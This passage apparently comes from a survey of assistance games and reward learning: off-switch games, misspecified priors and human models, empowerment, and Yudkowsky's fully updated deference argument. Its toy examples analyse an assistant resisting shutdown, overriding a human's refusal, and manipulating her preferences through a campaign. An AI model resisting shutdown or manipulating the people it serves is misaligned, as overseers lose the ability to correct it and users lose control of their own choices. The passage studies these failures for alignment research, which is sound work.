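Carey points out that a mistaken prior has the same effect as the sign error. If the assistant has the correct reward function but its prior rules out θ = 1, it values the risky option at 2 whatever the human recommends. A prior that gives θ = 1 even a tiny probability is far safer. Suppose the assistant expects the human to recommend the wrong option one time in 200. A recommendation of the safe option is then 199 times as likely if θ = 1 as if θ = 0. The assistant prefers the safe option once it gives θ = 1 a probability above 1/52, or about 2%. A single recommendation of the safe option is just enough to raise a prior probability of one in 10,000 above that threshold.

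Carey argues that an assistant whose prior contains no zeros would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors of their own. The off-switch theorems are therefore "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right.

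Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the assistant and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The assistant should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the remaining code is wrong. Carey thinks that a CIRL game could describe such an assistant, but leaves open how to construct one. The 10% and the −50 are invented, so the example shows that a small error can make deference fail, but not how often real errors would.

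### How much uncertainty to build in

If certainty is dangerous, a designer might want to make the assistant as uncertain as possible. To examine this idea, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine in the off-switch paper a designer who has to program the assistant before knowing which customer will own it. The designer learns the distribution of U across customers from market research, and each customer then gives the assistant a noisy signal of her own U. The designer can make the assistant more uncertain, and so more willing to wait for the customer's decision, by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

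In their simulations, the customer gets the most value when the assistant is exactly as uncertain as correct updating would make it. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens the assistant's incentive to leave its off switch working but lowers the value it provides. The loss is larger when the assistant has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

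An intercom can illustrate both errors. Suppose that customers tell the coffee assistant their favourite drink over an intercom, and that it hears them correctly 90% of the time. It proposes a drink, and the customer either accepts it or switches the machine off. If the assistant knows how reliable the intercom is, it proposes whatever it heard, and 90% of customers get their favourite. If the designer tells it that the intercom is right only 55% of the time, it is only 45% sure of espresso after hearing "espresso", so it still proposes a latte. It therefore proposes a latte to everyone, and the 40% who like espresso best switch it off and go without. If the designer instead tells it that the intercom never fails, hearing one word makes it certain, so it expects to gain nothing by waiting for the customer's decision.

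Too much caution is a much less serious mistake than too little when a wrong action can do serious harm, as in Carey's game, but a more serious one when the worst outcome is an unwanted latte. The designer can aim for the right amount of uncertainty only if the market research is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that it is, and leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

### Missing and superfluous features

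Milli and colleagues study what happens when the set of rewards the assistant considers possible is wrong. At each step, a human gives an order, and the assistant either follows it or does something else. As in the grid simulation, θ is a list of weights, here for the features of each option. To keep the analysis simple, they make the steps independent, so no action affects what the assistant can do later.

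"Should Robots Be Obedient?" measures the assistant's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with following every order. If its model is correct, the optimal assistant never has a negative advantage, and it obeys every order only if the human is rational. With an imperfect human, it learns more about her reward parameters θ over time and obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more errors she makes, the more it eventually gains by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are noisier evidence.

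An assistant can mistake a sensible order for an error when its list of features is incomplete. Suppose that a driverless car scores three routes on speed and scenery. The first scores −1 on both, the second 0 on both, and the third 1 on both. The third route is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less than zero, so no weights can make the second better than both of the others. So if a passenger orders the second route, the car will treat her order as a mistake. She may be avoiding a high bridge on the third route, but the car has no feature for bridges.

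In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, an assistant that was missing some of the features was less obedient than one with the correct model, and it could earn less reward than an assistant that always obeyed. An assistant with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but it still earned more than the assistant that always obeyed and eventually reached the largest possible advantage.

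The difference arises because an assistant with missing features may be unable to represent the true θ, while one with superfluous features can still represent it by giving the extra features zero weight. These features also give the assistant more ways to explain an unexpected order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

They also compare two ways of estimating θ. The optimal assistant uses the average of its belief, which depends on the prior. A simpler assistant ignores the prior and uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the θ that makes the human's orders so far most probable. If the size of its estimate is limited, the simpler assistant obeys her first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. The optimal assistant may not, because a strong enough prior can outweigh a single order.

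If the simpler assistant misjudges how noisy the human's choices are, it also still ranks the options in the same order, because the error scales its estimates of all the weights by the same factor. The same error can change the optimal assistant's choice. In the intercom example, after hearing "espresso", it makes an espresso if it believes the line is right 90% of the time and a latte if it believes the line is right 55% of the time. An assistant that used the maximum likelihood estimate would make an espresso in both cases. Milli and colleagues suggest for this reason that designers may not want the optimal policy. This is awkward for defining alignment as optimal play, because an assistant that is worse according to the model can be the better choice for anyone who doubts the model.

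### Detecting a bad fit

An assistant can test whether its list of features is adequate. In Milli and colleagues' version of the test, the assistant first obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been the first it received. If the list is adequate, an assistant that uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward should have obeyed nearly all the orders. If it would have refused many, its list is probably missing features, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

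With a trial period of ten orders, this assistant earned more than an untested one when features were missing, and did as well when none were. The test relies on how a maximum likelihood assistant treats first orders. Milli and colleagues knew of no comparably simple test for the optimal assistant.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention a related safeguard for actions that make no sense under any goal, such as putting a block far from the structure. They expect a robot that sees such an action to lose confidence and do nothing. The same idea would expose the coffee assistant's mistake about the macchiato, since 60 espressos in 100 mornings is extremely improbable under both of the tastes on its list.

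Carey gives a counterexample to the trial period. A human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. The assistant's software treats the two as a single action, and whenever the assistant performs that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial, the assistant sees the human take this single action every time, as it predicted, so it passes the test. It then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is to shut down, the assistant passes the test and ignores every later shutdown order.

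A test of this kind compares the assistant's predictions with its own record of events, so it can't detect an error that distorts both in the same way. The test is still useful despite Carey's example because it catches missing features, but an assistant that passes may have other faults.

### Larger sets of possible rewards

Another response is to make the set of possible rewards so large that it probably includes the true one. The Minecraft game partly does this with its 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, but all its possible rewards score blocks in the same way, so none of them describes a player who enjoys laying the roof herself. The neural network that the assistant used to predict blueprints also tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier predictions.

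Researchers who study learning rewards from imperfect feedback often assume that the true reward is among the candidates they consider. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) allows for people giving false answers when they compare two behaviours, but still assumes that their real reward function lies in the space the method searches.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop the fixed list. Their *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks. A language model proposes goals as the conversation goes on, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

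They tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the candidates always included the right answer in several wordings. A method that compared candidates two at a time ranked a right one first every time, while asking a model to choose the most likely candidate or to give probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. In the other version, a model generated the candidates from the question, so the right answer might not be among them. The pairwise method's accuracy fell to 33%, and every other method scored between 27% and 37%, including one that answered the question directly without a list.

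The method was flawless when the list contained the correct answer, but it had no advantage when the list might omit it. This test is small and uses quiz questions rather than people's goals, but it isolates the step that matters here. In the full tests on shopping, household tasks and coding, the list could change during the conversation. At least one version of the system matched or beat systems that kept no list of goals, though it cost somewhat more per round. Language models played the users and did most of the judging.

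Ma and colleagues do not claim that their system is optimal, and exact inference in their game is intractable. Their formal definition still needs probabilities for how the set of goals will change, and these can be wrong too. Leaving the list of goals open reduces the risk of omitting the true one, but optimal play in the larger game is still optimal only relative to a prior.

Rohin Shah, first author of the comparison between assistance and reward learning, expects every system to have a wrong model of something, so before he worries he wants to know exactly how a given error would lead to harm. Carey's game shows this for a sign error, and the simulations with missing features show it for an incomplete reward function, though both use toy settings. Shah has also said that the criticism would be correct if the plan were literally to run an optimal pair of policies for an assistance game,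 above all because the game keeps the reward function fixed while people change. He doesn't think the criticism carries over to AI systems in general, but it does apply to a definition of alignment as optimal play, which takes the optimal policy literally.

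## When the model of the human is wrong

An assistant can start with the right prior over rewards and still become certain of the wrong reward. Ana pressing the espresso button doesn't by itself show what she likes. If people press the button for their favourite drink, she likes espresso best. If they press the button for the drink they like least, she likes lattes best, and if they press at random, the assistant has learned nothing. To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant needs the probability that she would press espresso under each value of θ, which only its model of the human supplies.

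### The noisily rational model

Most assistants that learn from behaviour use some version of the noisily rational model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value) and β measures how reliable the person is. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) also weights each action by a prior probability, which could represent a habit. Ana's β is about 2.2, so the odds that she picks the better of two drinks are 3 to 1 if it is better by 0.5, 9 to 1 if it is better by 1, and 81 to 1 if it is better by 2.

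Under this model, the person is always most likely to choose the best option, however unreliable they are, as long as β is above zero. Their behaviour depends only on β multiplied by their values, so a careful person with mild preferences can act exactly like a careless person with strong ones. This is why Milli and colleagues' simpler assistant still ranked the options the same way when it misjudged how noisy the orders were. The same mistake would matter more to an assistant deciding whether Ana cares enough about her coffee to be worth interrupting.

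According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the rule predicts people's choices better than perfect rationality does on various data sets. But the rule treats every mistake as random noise, and people also make systematic mistakes.

### A bias that looks like a preference

Suppose Ana likes espresso best, but the latte button is where the espresso button was on her old machine, so half asleep she presses latte on six mornings out of ten. The assistant still assumes that people press the button for their favourite nine times in ten. After 100 mornings, with 60 lattes and 40 espressos, the evidence favours latte by 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1, as strongly as it favoured espresso in the macchiato example.

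In that example, the assistant's list left out the true reward. Here the list includes it, and the prior may also be correct. An assistant whose prior gives the truth too little weight recovers if its human model is right, because each press on average moves its belief toward the truth. With the wrong human model, each press on average moves its belief away from the truth, so more observations make the error worse. Even a prior of a million to one in favour of espresso would be cancelled out after about 32 mornings, and after 1,000 mornings the odds on latte would be around 10¹⁹⁰ to 1.

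The presses contain enough information to infer which drink the person prefers. Suppose the assistant knew about the old machine, and knew that on the new one espresso lovers press latte 60% of the time and latte lovers 95% of the time. The same 100 presses would favour espresso by about 10²⁴ to 1, because a latte lover would almost never press espresso 40 times out of 100.

Checking how well the model fits might catch this mistake, as it might with the macchiato. But if habit made Ana press latte 90 times in 100, she would behave exactly as the model expects a latte lover to behave, and no test on those presses could reveal the mistake.

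### Why simplicity does not separate wants from mistakes

The assistant might try to learn both Ana's reward function and her biases from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour is not enough for this, even if the assistant knows what she would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

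If the assistant assumes nothing about how the human plans, any reward function is compatible with what she does, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and simply produces her actual behaviour. The assistant has no safe policy to fall back on either. Everitt and colleagues showed that for any policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to Hume's point that no description of how things are settles how they ought to be.

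Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Three absurd descriptions of Ana are about as short as any description that fits her.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
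|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what Ana does | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Any program that describes Ana's planner and reward function determines her behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any row of the table, so no row can be much longer than the shortest correct description. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible description also gives a description of about the same length. If Ana is a slightly clumsy espresso lover, the reversed version is a person who hates espresso, is nearly always wrong about how to avoid it, and behaves exactly as Ana does.

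These proofs hold for any programming language in which such small changes take only a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible description is longer than the absurd ones. They point to anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they offered for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description of a person has to include many facts like this. It also has to include judgements about what counts as a mistake, and these differ between cultures and even between two answers from the same person.

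Ordinary ambiguity in IRL shrinks when the assistant watches people in more situations. This ambiguity may not, because the planner can contain a separate quirk for each situation. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a *normative assumption* would resolve it. This is a belief, not learnable from observation, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The noisily rational model is a strong normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann find a weaker one promising, which starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to fit a systematically irrational person.

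Observing a person's reasoning as well as their actions might also help. In one published example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Her reasoning differs in the two cases, though the call is the same. An assistant that could read her reasoning would still need to know which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob.

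The result shows that an assistant can't find Ana's true θ by observation alone, though she may still have one. The best response to the real Ana therefore depends on a judgement about her that her behaviour does not determine.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

A wrong human model could still lead to a good enough reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when this happens, assuming unlimited data. Their learner picks a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its human model were correct. They judge that reward function by whether it has the same best policies as the true one and, under a stricter standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

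Maximum causal entropy is a third model of the human, alongside noisy rationality and perfect optimality. It describes someone who wants reward but also wants some randomness in her own choices.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
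| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't guarantee the ranking |

The noisily rational model is therefore much safer than the assumption of perfect optimality. The condition in its row also explains why the assistant learns the wrong favourite for Ana. She presses latte more often than espresso, so her most frequent action is not the best one.

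The difference between the two columns matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose Ana likes espresso best, lattes second and tea least. She presses espresso 70% of the time, tea 20% and latte 10%, because the tea button is next to the espresso button and she sometimes misses. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality correctly learns that espresso is her favourite but wrongly ranks tea above lattes, so it makes her tea when the machine runs out of espresso.

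None of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world. Suppose Ana chooses a biscuit today over a cake tomorrow. The biscuit is worth 1 to her and the cake 2, but she values tomorrow's pleasure at 40% of today's, so the cake is worth 0.8 to her now. An assistant that thinks she values tomorrow's pleasure at 99% of today's concludes that the cake can't be worth more than about 1.01 to her. It may then bring her the biscuit when both are available today, though she would prefer the cake. Skalse and Abate call the result about discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

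Their test counts even a slightly wrong reward function as a failure. If the assumed discount rate is nearly right, they expect the learned ranking to be nearly right too. Some failures also disappear when the designer knows that the reward belongs to a limited class. For example, if only one event is ever rewarded, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike, and it is at most 1. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward, so the strictness of the earlier test was not the main reason for its negative results.

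In 2022, Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred reward by the ordinary distance between reward values. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny even when two rewards express opposite preferences. For example, an assistant that values a latte at 0.001 and an espresso at 0 is very close to one with the values swapped. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on errors about which options a person had. These errors can be catastrophic in some cases. If the kitchen was out of milk on the mornings when Ana chose espresso, her choices are little evidence of whether she prefers it.

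These theorems are about learning a reward function from a fixed policy, while an assistant in a CIRL game also acts and can ask questions. It still needs a model of the human, because it must assume something about how her answers depend on θ.

### When she is still finding out what she likes

The assistance game assumes that the human knows θ. But someone who has just bought a coffee machine with twelve settings doesn't yet know which one she likes best. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with a bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round the human asks for an option and the assistant decides which one she gets. She then sees the reward, but the assistant sees only her requests.

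If a person already knows what she likes and asks for the best option more often than any other, the assistant can simply give her whatever she has asked for most, and its expected total loss stays finite however long they play. The same policy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose that Ana enjoys her usual coffee half the time and would enjoy a new blend 80% of the time, but her first cup of the new blend is a bad one, so she goes back to her usual. Once the assistant serves her the usual as well, she never tries the new blend again, and she keeps asking for the usual, so the assistant keeps serving it.

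An assistant that models her learning can do much better. If she usually asks for the option with the best average so far, the assistant can occasionally give her a different one so that she gets a fair sample of them all. In one variant, where the assistant had to either act or let her choose, the trained assistant first tried the options on her behalf, then watched what she chose, and then settled on the option it estimated to be best.

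Chan and colleagues trained assistants for simulated learners with four options and 50 rounds, with a reward of 1 or 0 in each round. They compared assistants that had the right model of the learner with assistants that assumed the learner knew the best option and only sometimes made a mistake.

| How the simulated human learns | Change in total reward, correct model | Change in total reward, assuming she already knows |
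|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice after a success, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The changes are relative to no help, so the assistant that ignored learning was worse than no assistant in four of the five cases. The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the correct model, because the assistant's training was approximate. In a separate test, an assistant watched five choices and estimated the rewards. When it assumed that the human already knew the rewards, its estimate was worse than its starting guess for three of the five kinds of learner.

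The humans who learn best are not always the easiest to help. The second learner in the table repeats a choice after a good result and otherwise switches at random. This is a poor strategy because she never settles on the best option. But the assistant knows which option it gave her, so it can tell from her next request whether she liked it. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant helping her can do as well as the best possible learner that sees the rewards itself. In the simulation, the pair lost 3.5 compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2.

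All of the humans in this study were simple programs, so the numbers are not estimates of what a real assistant would lose. The study does show that dropping the assumption that the human knows θ changes what the optimal assistant does. A designer can still define optimal play by including the human's learning in the human model, but must then know how people learn. Most of the assistants with the wrong learning model helped some kinds of learner and harmed others.

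### When the assistant shapes the evidence

Ana's old machine gave her a bias before the assistant arrived, but the assistant can also create one. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, a forum post by Stuart Armstrong, criticizes the CIRL game for assuming that the human knows her own values and is rational, or noisily rational in one specific way. Suppose the assistant can manipulate the human at the start, through deception, a drug or very effective propaganda. If it does, she will pursue one reward function from then on, and if it doesn't, she will pursue another.

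The assistant now has to interpret a person whose behaviour depends on what it did to her. It could conclude that she is partly irrational and that her unmanipulated behaviour shows her real reward. But behaviour alone doesn't support that conclusion over the alternatives, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. If the assistant could already recognize which of its actions were manipulative, there would be no problem to solve. It could instead accept whichever reward function she ends up pursuing. It is then choosing her reward function through its first action, and it will tend to choose the one that is easier to satisfy.

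Armstrong also considers a reward function that depends on history, such as "espresso if nobody has manipulated me, and lattes if somebody has". Formally, an assistant that believes the human has such a θ only updates its belief about a fixed quantity, as the game requires. In practice, it still decides which drink she will want by choosing whether to manipulate her. Her behaviour also doesn't show how to compare the two halves of the reward function, because multiplying either half by a positive number leaves what she does unchanged. Whether manipulating her looks worthwhile to the assistant therefore depends on its prior.

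If θ is fixed, an assistant with one consistent model can't plan to push its own belief in a convenient direction, because Bayes' rule makes its expected later belief equal to its present one. It can still push its belief by accident if its model of the human ignores the effect of its own actions. To plan manipulation, it must assign some probability to a θ like the history-dependent one, and even a small probability can be enough.

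Suppose a good espresso is worth 1 to Ana, but the machine makes a good one only six times in ten. Lattes always turn out well and are worth 0.58 to her. Left alone, she orders espresso and gets 0.6 on average. The assistant could run a campaign that turns her into a committed latte drinker. It estimates a 10% chance that her true preferences would follow the campaign, making a latte worth 1. It calculates an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.622, so it runs the campaign. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this pattern, in which overriding someone gives a higher expected reward when the substitute reward is easy to satisfy and pursuing it does little harm to the original one.

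They find a stronger reason for an assistant to override someone who makes mistakes. If Ana gets less reward than she could under her own reward function, an assistant gains by changing her into someone who pursues that function perfectly, even if it is certain about what she wants. They admit that their formalism doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination. A designer could include these in the reward function, but would have to know that they matter and how much.

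A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that the CIRL game may be unable to represent manipulation, since both players see the whole state of the world apart from θ, which leaves no place for the human's changeable state of mind. Another thought the failing minor, because an AI can hardly be expected to work out what someone wants if she can't work it out herself, but Armstrong considers it fundamental. The second commenter's point is a fair limit on what to ask of an assistant, but it doesn't apply to the campaign, where Ana knew what she wanted until the assistant intervened.

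### Inferring biases together with rewards

One reply is to treat the person's biases as unknown, like her reward, and to learn both. De Peuter and Kaski point out that CIRL and related methods can include a person's biases only if the designer knows them beforehand. In their method, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over her reward and biases and updates it each time she acts. It mainly gives advice, such as "have you considered this option?", and she decides. They assume that she first picks the best action she can think of, then compares it with the suggestion, and is more likely to switch the better the suggestion looks to her.

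In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, this assistant earned the person more reward than methods that learned her reward function and then acted in her place. An assistant that inferred her biases did better than one that ignored them. A version that could also act on its own did better still, though De Peuter and Kaski note that this is somewhat less safe, because a person can reject bad advice but can't always stop an action.

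In the coffee machine example, joint inference corrects the assistant's mistake if the assistant also considers that Ana may like espresso best but press latte 60% of the time by habit. After 60 lattes and 40 espressos, this explanation is more than 10¹³ times as likely as an unbiased love of lattes. But if the assistant also considers that she may like lattes best but press espresso 40% of the time by habit, the two habit explanations predict the presses equally well, and only the assistant's prior can favor one over the other.

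Swapping the buttons would distinguish these two habits, because a habit tied to a position would stay with that position. The method therefore works when the designer can list plausible biases and the assistant sees situations in which they lead to different behaviour. The designer introduces the normative assumption by choosing this list. Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that some such assumption is necessary.

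### Helping without inferring rewards

Another approach doesn't infer the human's reward, much as a friend can clear a blocked path without knowing where someone is going. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant to increase the human's *empowerment*, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states she can reach by her own actions. It adds this quantity to an ordinary reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions.

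Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. They compared this assistant with one that infers her goal from her movements. When blocks trapped her in the centre, the results were as follows.

| Assistant | Trials in which she reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
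|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, without the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The inferring assistant failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, and the two stayed there forever. The empowering assistant avoids this because blocking a space reduces the number of spaces the person can reach. But it helps more slowly than an inferring assistant that has a short, correct list of goals.

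Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The copilot simulated random actions and used the spread of the craft's final positions as a stand-in for empowerment, which took less computation than calculating empowerment itself. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment bonus. They also found parts of the task easier with the bonus. If the bonus was too large, though, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many options open but prevented landing.

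*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the method to more complex settings. The extended version measures how strongly the human's current actions affect later events given how she actually behaves, rather than how much influence she could have in principle. An assistant trained this way scored highest in all three kitchen layouts of a cooperative cooking game. In one layout it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Its partner in the game was a program trained to imitate people, and the method has not been tried with real people.

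The 2024 paper describes the method as needing no human model. This is true of the training, where the assistant must be able to see which actions are the human's but never has to explain them. But the theorem that links empowerment to her reward assumes that she is noisily rational, that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world (a prior over θ), and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Under those conditions, high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. A person with Ana's habit of pressing the wrong button violates the first assumption. Two working buttons give her full control over which drink she gets, but she still gets the latte.

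Empowerment also assumes that more influence over the future is good for her, but people often choose to have less. The 2024 paper gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places. An assistant that maximized the family's options would have a reason to interfere with that choice.

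## The objection from fully updated deference

A wrong prior or a wrong human model would matter less if people could always switch off an assistant that had learned the wrong thing. In the off-switch theorems, an assistant that is unsure of the reward lets a rational human stop it. This protection may fail if the assistant can learn about the reward, because it then expects its uncertainty to shrink and may do better by staying on until that happens.

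Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. "Fully updated" describes an assistant that has learned all it can about the reward. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the argument as MIRI's reply to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley. Yudkowsky and Russell both answered questions for the essay, so it also records a short debate between them.

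### The argument as six premises

1. An assistant that maximizes the human's reward lets her switch it off only if it expects her to do better alone than it could do itself.
2. It can expect this only if what she does depends on the true reward.
3. If what she does depends on the true reward, the assistant can learn the reward by watching her.
4. So an assistant that learns well and acts more capably than she does expects more from staying on, learning and then acting than from letting her switch it off.
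5. The reward function it ends up with is the right one only if its prior and its human model were right.
6. An assistant that foresees all this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

Reward uncertainty therefore does not protect people from an assistant with a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human. Such an assistant ends up acting as if its designers had given it a fixed, wrong goal, and resists correction for the same reason any agent with a fixed goal does.

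### Replanting a garden

Suppose Ana's assistant is about to replant her garden. She wants a lawn, vegetables or flowers, and the assistant thinks the three are equally likely. It starts planting a lawn, and she walks towards the off switch. It infers that she doesn't want a lawn, which leaves vegetables and flowers at 50% each. The example on Arbital has the same structure, with three unnamed utility functions.

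Ana gets 100 if the assistant plants the right garden and 0 if it plants the wrong one. A garden of half vegetables and half flowers is worth only 30, because neither half is big enough. If she switches the assistant off, she will plant the garden herself, less well, and get 60.

| Assistant's choice | If she wants vegetables | If she wants flowers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant vegetables | 100 | 0 | 50 |
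| Plant flowers | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Plant half of each | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Let her switch it off | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which she wants with 90% accuracy, then plant | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Without the last row, the assistant should let Ana switch it off. She is a worse gardener than the assistant, but she knows what she wants, so it can expect 60 if it defers to her and 50 if it guesses. The advantage of deferring would disappear if a compromise worked well. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that thinks people want either paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half of each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

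More uncertainty strengthens the case for shutdown over guessing. With ten equally likely kinds of garden, a guess earns 10 on average, so shutdown is better if Ana does better than 10. Alexander points out that with a million possibilities, what people do would need to be only slightly related to the true reward to beat the AI's guess.

This advantage disappears in the last row, where the assistant ignores the switch, watches which seed catalogue Ana reads, and then plants. If it identifies her wish with probability q, it earns 100q on average, which is more than 60 whenever q is above 60%. Having ten kinds of garden to consider may slow its learning, but it doesn't lower what the assistant earns once it knows the answer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the general point that uncertainty about the reward matters only while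 there is still information to gain, but nevertheless finds the objection unconvincing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named this gap as a limitation of their off-switch game.

The argument requires a capable assistant. If it could learn Ana's wish with only 55% accuracy, or if she could plant a garden worth 95, it would still let her switch it off. Yudkowsky's claim to Alexander that it is "never the best course of action to let yourself be shut down" is too strong in general, but it is true of an assistant that learns accurately and acts much better than people do, which is the kind he worries about.

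### When the true reward is not on the list

So far Ana has gained from the assistant's disobedience, getting 90 instead of 60. Now suppose she really wants to keep the wild meadow that already grows there, which is not among the possibilities the assistant considers. If she switches the assistant off, she keeps the meadow, which is worth 60 to her. If it stays on, it sees her admiring the meadow flowers, concludes that she wants flowers, and digs up the meadow to plant roses, which is worth −100 to her.

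| Is the true reward on the list? | Assistant expects from shutdown | Assistant expects from staying on | Ana gets from shutdown | Ana gets from staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| No | 60 | 90 | 60 | −100 |

The assistant's estimates are the same in both rows, so it stays on in both. Carey's sign error produced the same failure, but here there was no programming mistake. The assistant started out uncertain, learned from what it saw, and became confident in the best option on an incomplete list.

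Ana might tell the assistant that she has heard its whole plan and still wants it off. But the assistant calculates that staying on is better for her by 30 whether she wants vegetables or flowers. Since neither preference explains her refusal, the refusal isn't evidence for one over the other, and the assistant treats it as a mistake.

A designer who knew that the list might be incomplete would calculate the value of staying on differently. Let m be the probability that the true reward is missing. Staying on is then worth 90(1 − m) − 100m, which is less than 60 if m is above about 16%. If digging up the meadow were worth −10,000, the threshold would be about 0.3%. So even a designer who is 99% sure of the list should want the switch to work when a mistake would be that bad. The assistant doesn't make this calculation, because its prior gives a missing reward zero probability.

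### Making the reward unobservable

Since the problem comes from learning, a designer might try to build an assistant that believes it can't learn the reward. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers several ways to do this and argues that each either removes the reason to defer or leaves the problem unchanged.

Suppose the assistant believes that nothing Ana does shows whether she wants vegetables or flowers. Then it must also believe that the garden she would plant alone has no connection to what she wants. It would expect her to plant the right one half the time and earn 30 on average, while its own guess would earn 50, so it has no reason to let her take over. If it believes instead that she would plant what she wants, it can stay on, let her plant the first row, and learn from that row which garden she wants.

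Her behaviour could be uninformative and still valuable if she could plant a mixed garden worth 60 to her whatever her preferences. But then the assistant, as the better gardener, would plant a mixed garden worth more than 60.

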